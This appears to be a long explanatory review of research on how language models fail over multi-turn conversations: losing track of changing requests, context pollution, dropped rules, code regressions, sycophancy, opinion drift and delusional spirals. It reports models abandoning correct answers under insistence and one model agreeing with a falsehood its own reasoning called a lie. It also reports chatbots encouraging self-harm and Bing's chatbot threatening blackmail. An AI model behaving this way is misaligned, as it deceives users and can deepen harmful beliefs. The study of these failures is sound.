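In Intent-Eval, the user changes at most one requirement. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let the request change several times. They distinguish three kinds of change, which they illustrate with a user looking for a restaurant in New York:

- **Reveal:** the user adds a detail, such as being vegan. What the user wants stays the same, but the model knows more about it.
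- **Revise:** the user replaces a detail, such as New York with Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the earlier details carry over.

The researchers build each conversation backwards, starting with an existing task that has a known answer and making it the user's final request. A language model then writes the earlier turns, which include values that the user will replace and tasks that lead up to the final one. Because the conversation always ends at the original task, the known answer still applies, and no language model has to judge the reply.

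The main test used two changes of each kind, spread over seven turns. These are the results for GPT 5.5, with 200 maths problems, 100 tasks each for databases and search, and 50 for software:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
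| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The other eight models also did worse on nearly every kind of task when the request kept changing. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, and revising a request probably didn't really improve the software. Three models scored zero on software after six changes. At least some of those zeros are weak evidence of poor understanding, because agents such as GPT 5.1 used up the 100 tool calls they were allowed per turn, mostly on searching through files.

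Switching tasks did the most harm on maths and databases, where the pattern is clearest. The model has to drop most of the old task but keep the parts that still apply. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% in those with two switches. When they restated the full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5's database score after switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored from a single message. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from losing track of the request, but not all of it. A similar gap remained after Laban and colleagues' recap.

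Plain revisions did little harm here, which seems to conflict with Intent-Eval. The wording may explain part of the difference. A user who says "How about Brooklyn?" names the new value in the same message that makes the change. In Intent-Eval, the message that makes the change never repeats the value, so the model has to look back to find what "as proposed" refers to. The two studies also used different models and conversations, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to test.

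### How much of its own writing a model needs

The transcript also contains the model's old replies, which are usually longer than the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested the effect of removing those replies. They took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns from WildChat and a similar collection called ShareLM. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each message after the first with different amounts of history. GPT-5 compared every answer with the one the same model gave when it had the full history.

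| What the model sees besides the new message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| All the user's messages, and each reply cut to one sentence | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often as good |
| All the user's messages, and a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat lower quality, about as relevant |
| Nothing | Much worse |

When given one-sentence summaries instead of the full history, three of the four models wrote answers that were as good or better, and all four stayed at least as relevant. The summaries and the last-turn version used about an eighth as much text as the full history. Answers written from summaries were about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less of what they had already written. In one conversation about a training method for neural networks, the model with the full history responded to the user's third question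 mostly by answering the second one again.

The history matters so little partly because people often don't refer to it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that made sense on their own, such as a question about Python in the middle of a chat. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on a reply, and 33.1% referred back without saying what should change.

The model needs its old replies when the user refers to something that appears only in them. In one conversation, the model supplied a list of references, and the user wrote, "The second one is not working." The model needs that list to identify the reference, but it doesn't need its other replies. In another conversation, the user asked several questions about a passage pasted into the first message, so the user's messages alone were enough to answer them. A third user wanted a plan for some storage drives and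 answered the model's questions with a numbered list of needs. That list was detailed enough for the model to write a new plan without seeing the old one.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The old replies in the main experiment came from the original conversations, so the models weren't reading their own replies. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own replies in the history, two models did better without them, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them. The researchers also limited Qwen3-4B to 1,024 tokens per answer, including its reasoning, and the judge criticised answers that stopped mid-sentence. This limit favours any history that leads to shorter answers. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since one of the researchers agreed with it on quality in 74 of 80 cases.

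### Context pollution

Keeping old replies can also do harm, which the researchers call *context pollution*. In one chat, the user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as points on a flat chart. GPT-5.2's code used a setting called "jaccard", which measures how similar two items are. Two turns later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning another method of the same kind. With its old code in the context, GPT-5.2 copied the setting into the new program. Huang and colleagues count this as a bug because they found the setting incompatible with the t-SNE software. Without the old replies, the model left the setting out.

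Factual errors can carry over in the same way. Qwen3 wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels narrated by children. When the user next asked for an abstract of an essay that mentioned neither book, the model included both in the abstract.

To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. It found pollution in 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations. The most common kind was continuing with an earlier task or assumption when the user had asked for something else (39 cases). Faulty code accounted for 30 cases and false facts for 27.

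Models generally get worse as the context grows, so length alone might have caused these faults. To test this, the researchers took the 96 replies in those three groups, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia passages of the same length, and ran the model again. The checker found no pollution in any of the new replies. This is good evidence that length wasn't the cause, but the perfect result was partly to be expected, because the passages contained no code or assumptions that the model could plausibly carry over. Some of the faults would probably also have disappeared if the model had been rerun with the original history, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

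Maths gives a firmer test because the answers are either right or wrong. On 103 of Laban and colleagues' sharded maths problems, removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. This supports the view that a model's early attempts at an answer make its later answers less accurate, but they can't be the whole cause because the recovery was only partial.

### Why one mistake can lead to more

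In these examples, a particular error reappears. Earlier errors can also make a model worse at work that doesn't depend on them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* using a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time.

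Accuracy fell as the turns went by. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, the researchers wrote the model's side of the history themselves, chose how many of its earlier totals were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still passed.

Length alone hardly affected the largest models, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones every model made, including models with over 200 billion parameters. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. It fits the Bayesian account of steering, since a history full of wrong sums is evidence that this is a conversation in which sums come out wrong. Larger models are better at continuing a text to match what came before, which would explain why size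 didn't help.

Reasoning before answering did help. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. A model can add up a list afresh, so the result may not extend to requests like "Use TSNE instead", which a model can't follow without looking back at the conversation. GPT-5.2 also reasons before it answers, and about one in seven of its replies in the real conversations still showed pollution.

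### Breaking a rule without contradicting it

Users can notice an open contradiction by comparing two statements, but it is harder to notice when a model silently stops following a rule it has accepted. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, separates these two failures with puzzles whose rules arrive over 4 to 10 turns. In one puzzle, seven people sit at a round table. The user first says that Karen must have seat 3, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, puts her there. Three turns later, after several more rules about who may sit next to whom, the model puts her in seat 4. It hasn't denied the rule about seat 3, and might well have included it if asked to list the rules.

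Kawada's software keeps a list of the rules so far. After each turn, it checks whether any arrangement could satisfy them all and whether the model's answer does. If no arrangement could, the rules contradict each other. If the rules are compatible but the answer breaks one, the model has dropped a rule. Kawada calls this second problem "satisfiable drift", although it can happen in a single step. In the most successful set-up, the software reports any problem to the model and lets it try again up to twice.

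Even with these retries, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open model, fell from 93% correct at turn one to 40% at turn ten. Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. Across the four models tested, dropped rules made up 98% to 100% of the remaining errors.

That last figure is less informative than it sounds, because the design makes contradictions unlikely. Kawada generated the puzzles so that the user's rules never conflict, and the list contains only those rules, as another step of the software reads them, so a contradiction can appear only if the software misreads a rule. The experiment gives clear evidence that models often break rules they have been given, but not that they seldom contradict themselves in ordinary conversation.

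There is also no version with all the rules in one message. By turn ten, the model has to satisfy about 17 rules at once, which would be harder than satisfying two however they were delivered. Without a single-message version to compare against, nobody can tell how much of the fall is due to the conversation rather than the number of rules.

### Working code that stops working

Programmers call it a regression when a change to a program breaks something that worked before. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for regressions in eight-turn conversations. They started from 542 short Python tasks, followed each with the same seven requests, and told the model to keep what already worked. After every turn, they reran the task's original tests. The table gives the percentage that passed for three of the six models, all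 from 2024.

| Turn | What the user asks for | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function itself | 90.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| 2 | Checks that reject invalid input | 79.9 | 81.3 | 63.0 |
| 3 | Support for numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 49.5 |
| 4 | Storing results for reuse | 75.1 | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| 5 | An extra function | 75.1 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 6 | Reorganising the code as a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 47.4 |
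| 7 | Logging and statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 47.7 |
| 8 | A faster algorithm | 72.4 | 75.8 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, the final solution passed fewer of the original tests than the first one did in 40% to 73% of tasks. Even among tasks that a model had fully solved in the first turn, 46% to 82% had a solution that failed some of those tests by the eighth turn.

Clashes between new code and old caused more failures than forgetting did. Four of the researchers labelled 384 failures by hand, and 48 of these were errors already present in the first turn. Of the other 336, 64% were such clashes, 24% were forgotten requirements, and 12% came from code that had grown too large or lost pieces when the model rewrote it. In the most common clash, the model followed the latest request too broadly, so the new checks from turn 2 or 3 rejected input that the original task allowed.

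Some of these clashes may come from the requests themselves. Ma and colleagues used the same seven requests for every task, and they acknowledge that some are unnatural for certain problems. For example, "Accept numbers written as text" conflicts with the purpose of a function that is meant to treat "12" as text. The instructions still required the model to keep the old behaviour, but a programmer who saw the conflict would probably have asked about it. The tests also cover only the original task, so they don't measure whether the models carried out the later requests.

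### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a model handles each turn correctly with probability p, that the turns are independent, and that it never repairs a mistake. The chance of n turns without an error is then

P(no error in n turns) = pⁿ

Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find how long a conversation can get before that chance falls below some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of an error in each turn | No error in 10 turns | No error in 20 | No error in 50 | Turns until an error is more likely than not |
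|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 693 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 |

A model that is right 95% of the time is more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 14. Small improvements matter even when the error rate is already low. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the conversation can run ten times as long before an error becomes more likely than not.

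The formula fits Kawada's puzzles surprisingly well. The user adds about the same number of rules in each turn, so an answer at turn ten has to satisfy about ten times as many as at turn one. If gpt-oss-120b satisfies one turn's rules 93% of the time, it should satisfy ten turns' rules 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, of the time. The measured figure was 40%. Qwen3-8B satisfies one turn's rules 72% of the time, which gives 0.72¹⁰, or 4%, for ten turns, and the measured figure was 6%. Most of the steep fall could therefore come from the growing number of rules, without the models getting any worse at handling each one.

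The programming study fits less well. GPT-4o lost 11% of its score with the second turn, 5% with the third, and less than 2% over the next four together, whereas a constant rate of loss would have been about 3% per turn. The risk depended much more on what the user asked for than on how long the conversation had lasted.

Self-conditioning can't affect the first mistake, because until then the model has no mistakes of its own to read. The chance of a conversation with no errors is therefore the same with or without it. But self-conditioning increases the number of errors that follow the first one, which makes it more valuable to catch that one early.

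Real conversations also allow repairs, which the formula leaves out. Suppose that a correct conversation goes wrong in 5% of turns, and that once it has gone wrong, each turn has a chance c of putting it right. In the long run, the share of turns spent in the wrong state is

0.05 / (0.05 + c)

If each turn has a 5% chance of introducing an error and a 5% chance of repairing an outstanding one, the conversation is wrong half the time in the long run. If the user or the model repairs half of the outstanding errors in each turn, that share falls to 9%. If nobody repairs anything, every conversation eventually goes wrong and stays wrong. A dropped rule is dangerous because nobody can repair it until the user notices it.

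## When the model changes its stated opinion

Pointing out a model's mistake helps only if the model then changes its answer. But a model that changes its answer after every objection will also abandon correct answers. A model's *stated opinion* is the answer or judgement it gives on a question, such as a date or whether a plan is risky. The opinion has changed if the model answers the same question differently later in the conversation.

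### Evidence, insistence and earlier answers

Some changes are justified, such as when the user quotes a document that proves the model wrong. But a model may also change its opinion because the user insists, which is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It can also make the opposite error and keep an answer because it has already given it, even when the user has good evidence against it.

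Early users of ChatGPT in late 2022 found that it would deny plain contradictions between its replies. A 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues is the usual reference for sycophancy, which researchers trace partly to training on people's preferences. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*).

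*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) expresses the difference between evidence and insistence as two conditions. Let π be the probabilities of the model's possible answers to a question Q, given some evidence C and some pressure P from the user:

- **Pressure independence:** π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)
- **Evidence responsiveness:** π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q), where C′ is different evidence

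A good model has to meet both conditions, since one that never changes its answer meets the first but fails the second. Both conditions are still rough. Any change satisfies the second, even one in the wrong direction. Under the first, a claim of authority counts for nothing, but a pharmacist's objection to a dose carries some information.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a better definition of sycophancy for factual questions, in which the model moves towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the account of steering above, gives the size of the justified change. The paper uses the rule as a standard and doesn't assume that models follow it.

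To tell the cases apart, an experiment has to vary evidence and pressure separately. *BeliefScope* (2026) points out that many earlier tests changed only the pressure, so they can't show how much each contributes when a user brings both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares four conditions:

| What follows the model's first answer | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the model knows the answer |
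| The user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" | Giving way to pressure |
| A reference note with real evidence | Updating on evidence |
| The same evidence, worded as the user's own opinion | Whether it matters who supplies the evidence |

### One objection counted three times

Suppose a model holds an answer at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, and the user says, "I don't think that's right." How far confidence should fall depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. If they object three times as often when the answer is wrong, the objection is evidence worth 3 to 1 against it:

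odds after the objection = 9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1

That is 75%, so the model should be less sure but keep its answer. The user then repeats the objection twice without adding anything. A model that treats each repetition as new evidence ends up on the other side:

| Times the model counts the objection | Odds that the answer is right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 3 | 75% |
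| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 to 27 | 25% |

Confidence should stay near 75% when the same user repeats an objection. Someone who has objected once will often insist whether they are right or wrong, so the repetition is almost no evidence, unless the user has looked up the answer in the meantime. The last row would be correct if three people had objected independently.

A model can also cling to an opinion because of the same mistake. Suppose it treats its own first answer, which is still in the context, as separate evidence worth 3 to 1 in favour. Its confidence rises from 90% to 96% without any new evidence, and an objection worth 3 to 1 against only brings it back to 90%.

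These numbers are invented, but repetition alone does affect some models. In simulations of social media, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that every model tested except GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements as truer than new ones.

### Hiding the model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both mistakes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and recorded the probability it gave each option. In the second turn, they either left the model's answer in the context or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer this way wouldn't work on people, who remember what they have just said.

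The second turn also included an answer from another model, the adviser, and stated that adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the main model's, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answers. The main model, Google's small Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of conditions.

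Gemma changed its initial answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the initial answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points higher than the evidence justified.

Gemma did more than copy its earlier answer. When the researchers replaced its correct answers with wrong ones in an easy task about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. The effect disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer had come from a different model. The effect therefore depends on the answer being labelled as Gemma's own, as every earlier reply is in an ordinary chat.

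Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it only slightly too far (1.10 times). The model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the probability that the adviser is right.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching is justified below | Gemma usually switched below |
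|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip. Gemma still usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was at least 77%.

When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out. Gemma's final confidence was about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore look fairly sensible in an ordinary conversation while making both errors.

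GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept answers they could see. But nobody in this experiment insisted on anything, and the advice came from a supposed model, not a user. Kumaran and colleagues add that simple sycophancy should exaggerate agreement as well as disagreement, which isn't what they found.

### How long models hold out

Hong and colleagues tested insistence directly in five-turn conversations. In one part, they told a model which side to take on each of 100 debate questions. The user then sent the same message four times, disagreeing and asking for the model's thoughts in about 250 words. The message closely resembles the repeated objection above because it contains no argument.

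One study counted how many turns, up to five, a model held its position before first abandoning it, and how often it changed sides. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B held its position for 0.83 turns on average and changed sides 2.63 times out of a possible four. The largest version of the same model held for 4.90 turns, and GPT-4o held for 4.67.

GPT-4o did much worse when the user's question contained an assumption. It held its position for 2.92 turns when the assumption was a false belief and 1.23 when it was a stereotype. In these tests, the user brought up something new each time, including a supposed study or statistic in favour of the stereotype, so some of the models may have been responding to what looked like evidence. The debates avoid this problem, but the researchers assigned the positions, so the debates test whether a model follows an instruction as much as whether it keeps an opinion.

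Five turns are also too few to show the full effect. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who confidently argues for a false belief with another model for up to 25 turns. The simulated user read each reply and had to find a new argument each time. A conversation counted as a collapse if the tested model stated the false belief as a general fact in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that collapsed.

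| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't give the right answer at the start. Most of the other collapses on false beliefs came in the first ten turns, but some came later. GPT-5.6 Terra's collapse rate, for example, rose from 45% after ten turns to 65% after 25.

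In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this at turn 9. At turn 12 it agreed with the user. In its reasoning for that reply, the model called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't contain one.

This pattern was common. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of collapses, so the models had usually not lost track of the right answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that a model in this situation chooses to please the user, but the evidence does not establish this. Visible reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced a reply, and a correct fact can appear there as one of several views under consideration.

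The model's position weakened after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of appeals to logic and 21.6% of plain disagreements. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening, so the comparison doesn't prove that emotion works better.

The collapse rates also depend heavily on the simulated user's skill. With fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations, instead of 50%. The results show how far models can be pushed, but few real users argue this well or for this long, so the rates don't estimate how often models collapse in everyday use.

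*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used shorter and more ordinary conversations, with five messages from a simulated user. In one example, a team lead is angry about a colleague's missed deadline, calls it deliberate without any evidence, and wants help with a complaint. Across 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy, the rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures that the judging model cited, 94% came after the first reply. The sycophancy rates are also higher than normal use would give, because the researchers preferred scenarios in which another model had already failed.

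### When giving way is right

Users are often right, and they may know things about their own work that the model can't. The 3-to-1 objection shouldn't overturn an answer held at 90%, but it should overturn one held at 60%:

3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, or 33%

The break-even point is 75%, so a model that kept every answer would be wrong to do so whenever it started below that. Users would also be unable to correct it. In the sharded experiments, for example, a user who noticed that the model had invented four kinds of pastry could not have got it to change its answer.

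A test that counts every change of opinion as a failure rewards stubbornness. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hong and colleagues, for failing to separate yielding to pressure from justified updates. Their own rules require the model to resist pressure and to update on evidence. If the team lead says "I need you to take my side", the model should still hold that nothing proves the colleague caused the delay on purpose. If the team lead then produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to doing so, the model should change its view.

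None of the eight models tested failed to update its view when given good evidence, although about 54 of the scenarios were written to test for this. That remained true when the researchers told the models to put accuracy first. The instruction cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the main drawback was that the model became colder. In the conversations that tested for this, the rate at which it ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

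Training a model to resist pressure may be riskier than instructing it to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* treats factual sycophancy and useful updating as linked, and describes separating them as an open goal. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* argues that training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting evidence. The four models it studied have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the problem may be smaller in the larger models most people use.

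### Opinions that shift as the context grows

Opinions can also change when the user never objects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, had them discuss or read something, and asked again. The discussions were about moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety questions, and another model argued the opposite side for up to ten rounds. In the reading tests, the models answered political questions before and after reading texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures.

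| Model | Changed after a debate | Changed after persuasion | Changed after reading | Changed after doing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The persuasion figures are for information-based arguments, which persuaded GPT-5 more than appeals to empathy or values did. The models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the actions they chose changed more gradually and kept changing as the conversation went on.

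After reading, the models generally shifted their stated opinions towards the politics of the text. To find out whether particular facts were responsible, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but the shifts didn't consistently get smaller. They conclude that the general framing of a long text matters more than specific information in it. This fits the Bayesian picture, in which every page is a little more evidence about what kind of text should come next, but they tested only two models on ten questions.

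It's harder to say which of these changes are faults. Nobody can calculate how far a good argument about a moral dilemma should move a model, and a model that learns nothing from a book it reads isn't useful. Some answers would also have changed if the researchers had asked the same question twice, because each reply is sampled. The clearest problem is that a user who asks for an opinion at the end of a long session may not know that the answer partly reflects what the model has read.

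### How user and model can reinforce each other

The experiments so far simulate a user whose views don't change, but a real user's views can change along with the model's. If the model agrees with a doubtful idea, the user may become more confident and state it more strongly, which makes the model more likely to agree again. Journalists and researchers call this a *delusional spiral* when the user ends up firmly believing something outlandish.

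Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to find out whether this could happen to a perfectly rational person. A simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in line with her current confidence.
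2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just gave.
4. She updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds on a belief by 3/2. Twelve more reports for the belief than against it take her from 50% to over 99% confidence, because (3/2)¹² is about 130. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted a catastrophic spiral whenever she reached 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

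Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half of the conversations ended in a spiral, because the user's early opinions, rather than the facts, determined what she came to believe. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the user voices the false belief, the chatbot can support it truthfully if at least one of the two facts favors it. This happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds, whereas a chatbot that picks a fact at random would support the belief in 40%. Selectively presenting true facts is therefore enough to strengthen a false belief, for as long as the user keeps expressing it.

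Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic could quickly detect constant flattery and discount it, but a chatbot that flattered her only some of the time put her in more danger.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same basic error. The chatbot produces examples on the assumption that the user's idea is right, and the user counts them as independent support. The user hears their own opinion again and treats it as new evidence, as a model can do when a user repeats an objection.

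These results show that sycophancy could cause spirals even when the user is rational. They don't show how often this happens. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but its only source of information is the chatbot. Real people reason less carefully, though they can also ask a friend or read a newspaper.

### Evidence from real conversations

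*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, they or their families said, had suffered psychological harm. Many of them believed that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers'. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. That figure includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, but 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted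 self-harm in 9.9%.

The study provides evidence of real harm but can't show how common it is, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. The study also can't show which chatbot behaviors led to the harm, because it has no similar logs from people who weren't harmed.

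*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines who influenced whom in logs from 19 such users. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the log odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect then fades. The researchers estimated the effect's initial strength and its half-life, which they measured in messages from the speaker being influenced.

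| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 messages |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

A version of the statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse, which supports a feedback loop between the two. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's effect on itself was the largest, roughly tripling the odds that it would send another delusional message. This resembles context pollution, in which a chat model continues from its own earlier mistakes.

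Mehta and colleagues stress that their method finds patterns over time and can't prove causes. A conversation that stays on one strange topic would also produce runs of delusional messages on both sides. The language model that labelled the messages could add to these runs, because it saw the three preceding messages when it judged each one. An experiment could settle the question, but deliberately encouraging people's delusions would be unethical.

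OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), which explains that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement confirms that the problem exists but gives no figures to show how large it was.

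OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Safeguards that check each message separately can miss a warning sign spread over fifty messages, because it may not stand out in any one of them.

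## How character and instructions shift in long conversations

Over a long conversation, a model's whole manner can change, not just its opinion on one question. A model's *character*, which many papers call its persona, is the stable manner, values and self-description that its replies show. *Drift* is gradual movement away from a character or an instruction without anyone asking for the change.

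Researchers use "persona drift" for two different things, and both are easy to confuse with a third.

| What happens | Example | What set the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction loses force | The system prompt asks for sarcasm, and after 20 turns the replies are polite | Text in the context |
| The default character changes | With no instructions about character, a cautious assistant begins to promise the user lifelong companionship | Post-training |
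| The model takes on a requested role | The user asks for a pirate and gets one | The user's request, so this isn't drift |

Once the model has taken on a requested role, the request is an instruction that can lose force like any other.

### Two views of a model's character

Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue agent as playing a role. The opening text describes a character, and the most plausible continuation is what that character would say. The agent "generates a distribution of characters" and narrows it as the dialogue goes on, more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied a part in advance. It similarly keeps a range of possible objects open when it plays twenty questions. On this account, there is no true voice behind the characters.

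The opening description of the character is short, so the conversation soon extends or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the agent into a very different role without meaning to. These roles come from the novels, screenplays and articles in the training data.

Bing's chatbot is the paper's best-known example. In February 2023 Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its search engine, and users reported that it threatened them with blackmail, declared its love for them and expressed existential despair. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was playing roles from familiar stories, such as the rejected lover in a love triangle or the science-fiction machine that attacks people to protect itself. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any strange behaviour, since the training data probably includes a story in which a character behaves that way.

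The paper is also explicitly about base models, which have had no post-training with reinforcement learning. A rival view is that post-training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, which it keeps unless something causes it to change.

If the role-play account is right, the character should follow the conversation wherever it leads, and the starting description should matter less as text accumulates. If the model instead has a settled default character, it should stay close to that character on most subjects, and unusual roles should wear off. In the Bayesian terms used above for steering, post-training gives one character a high prior and the conversation supplies evidence for others. The two views differ on how strong that prior is.

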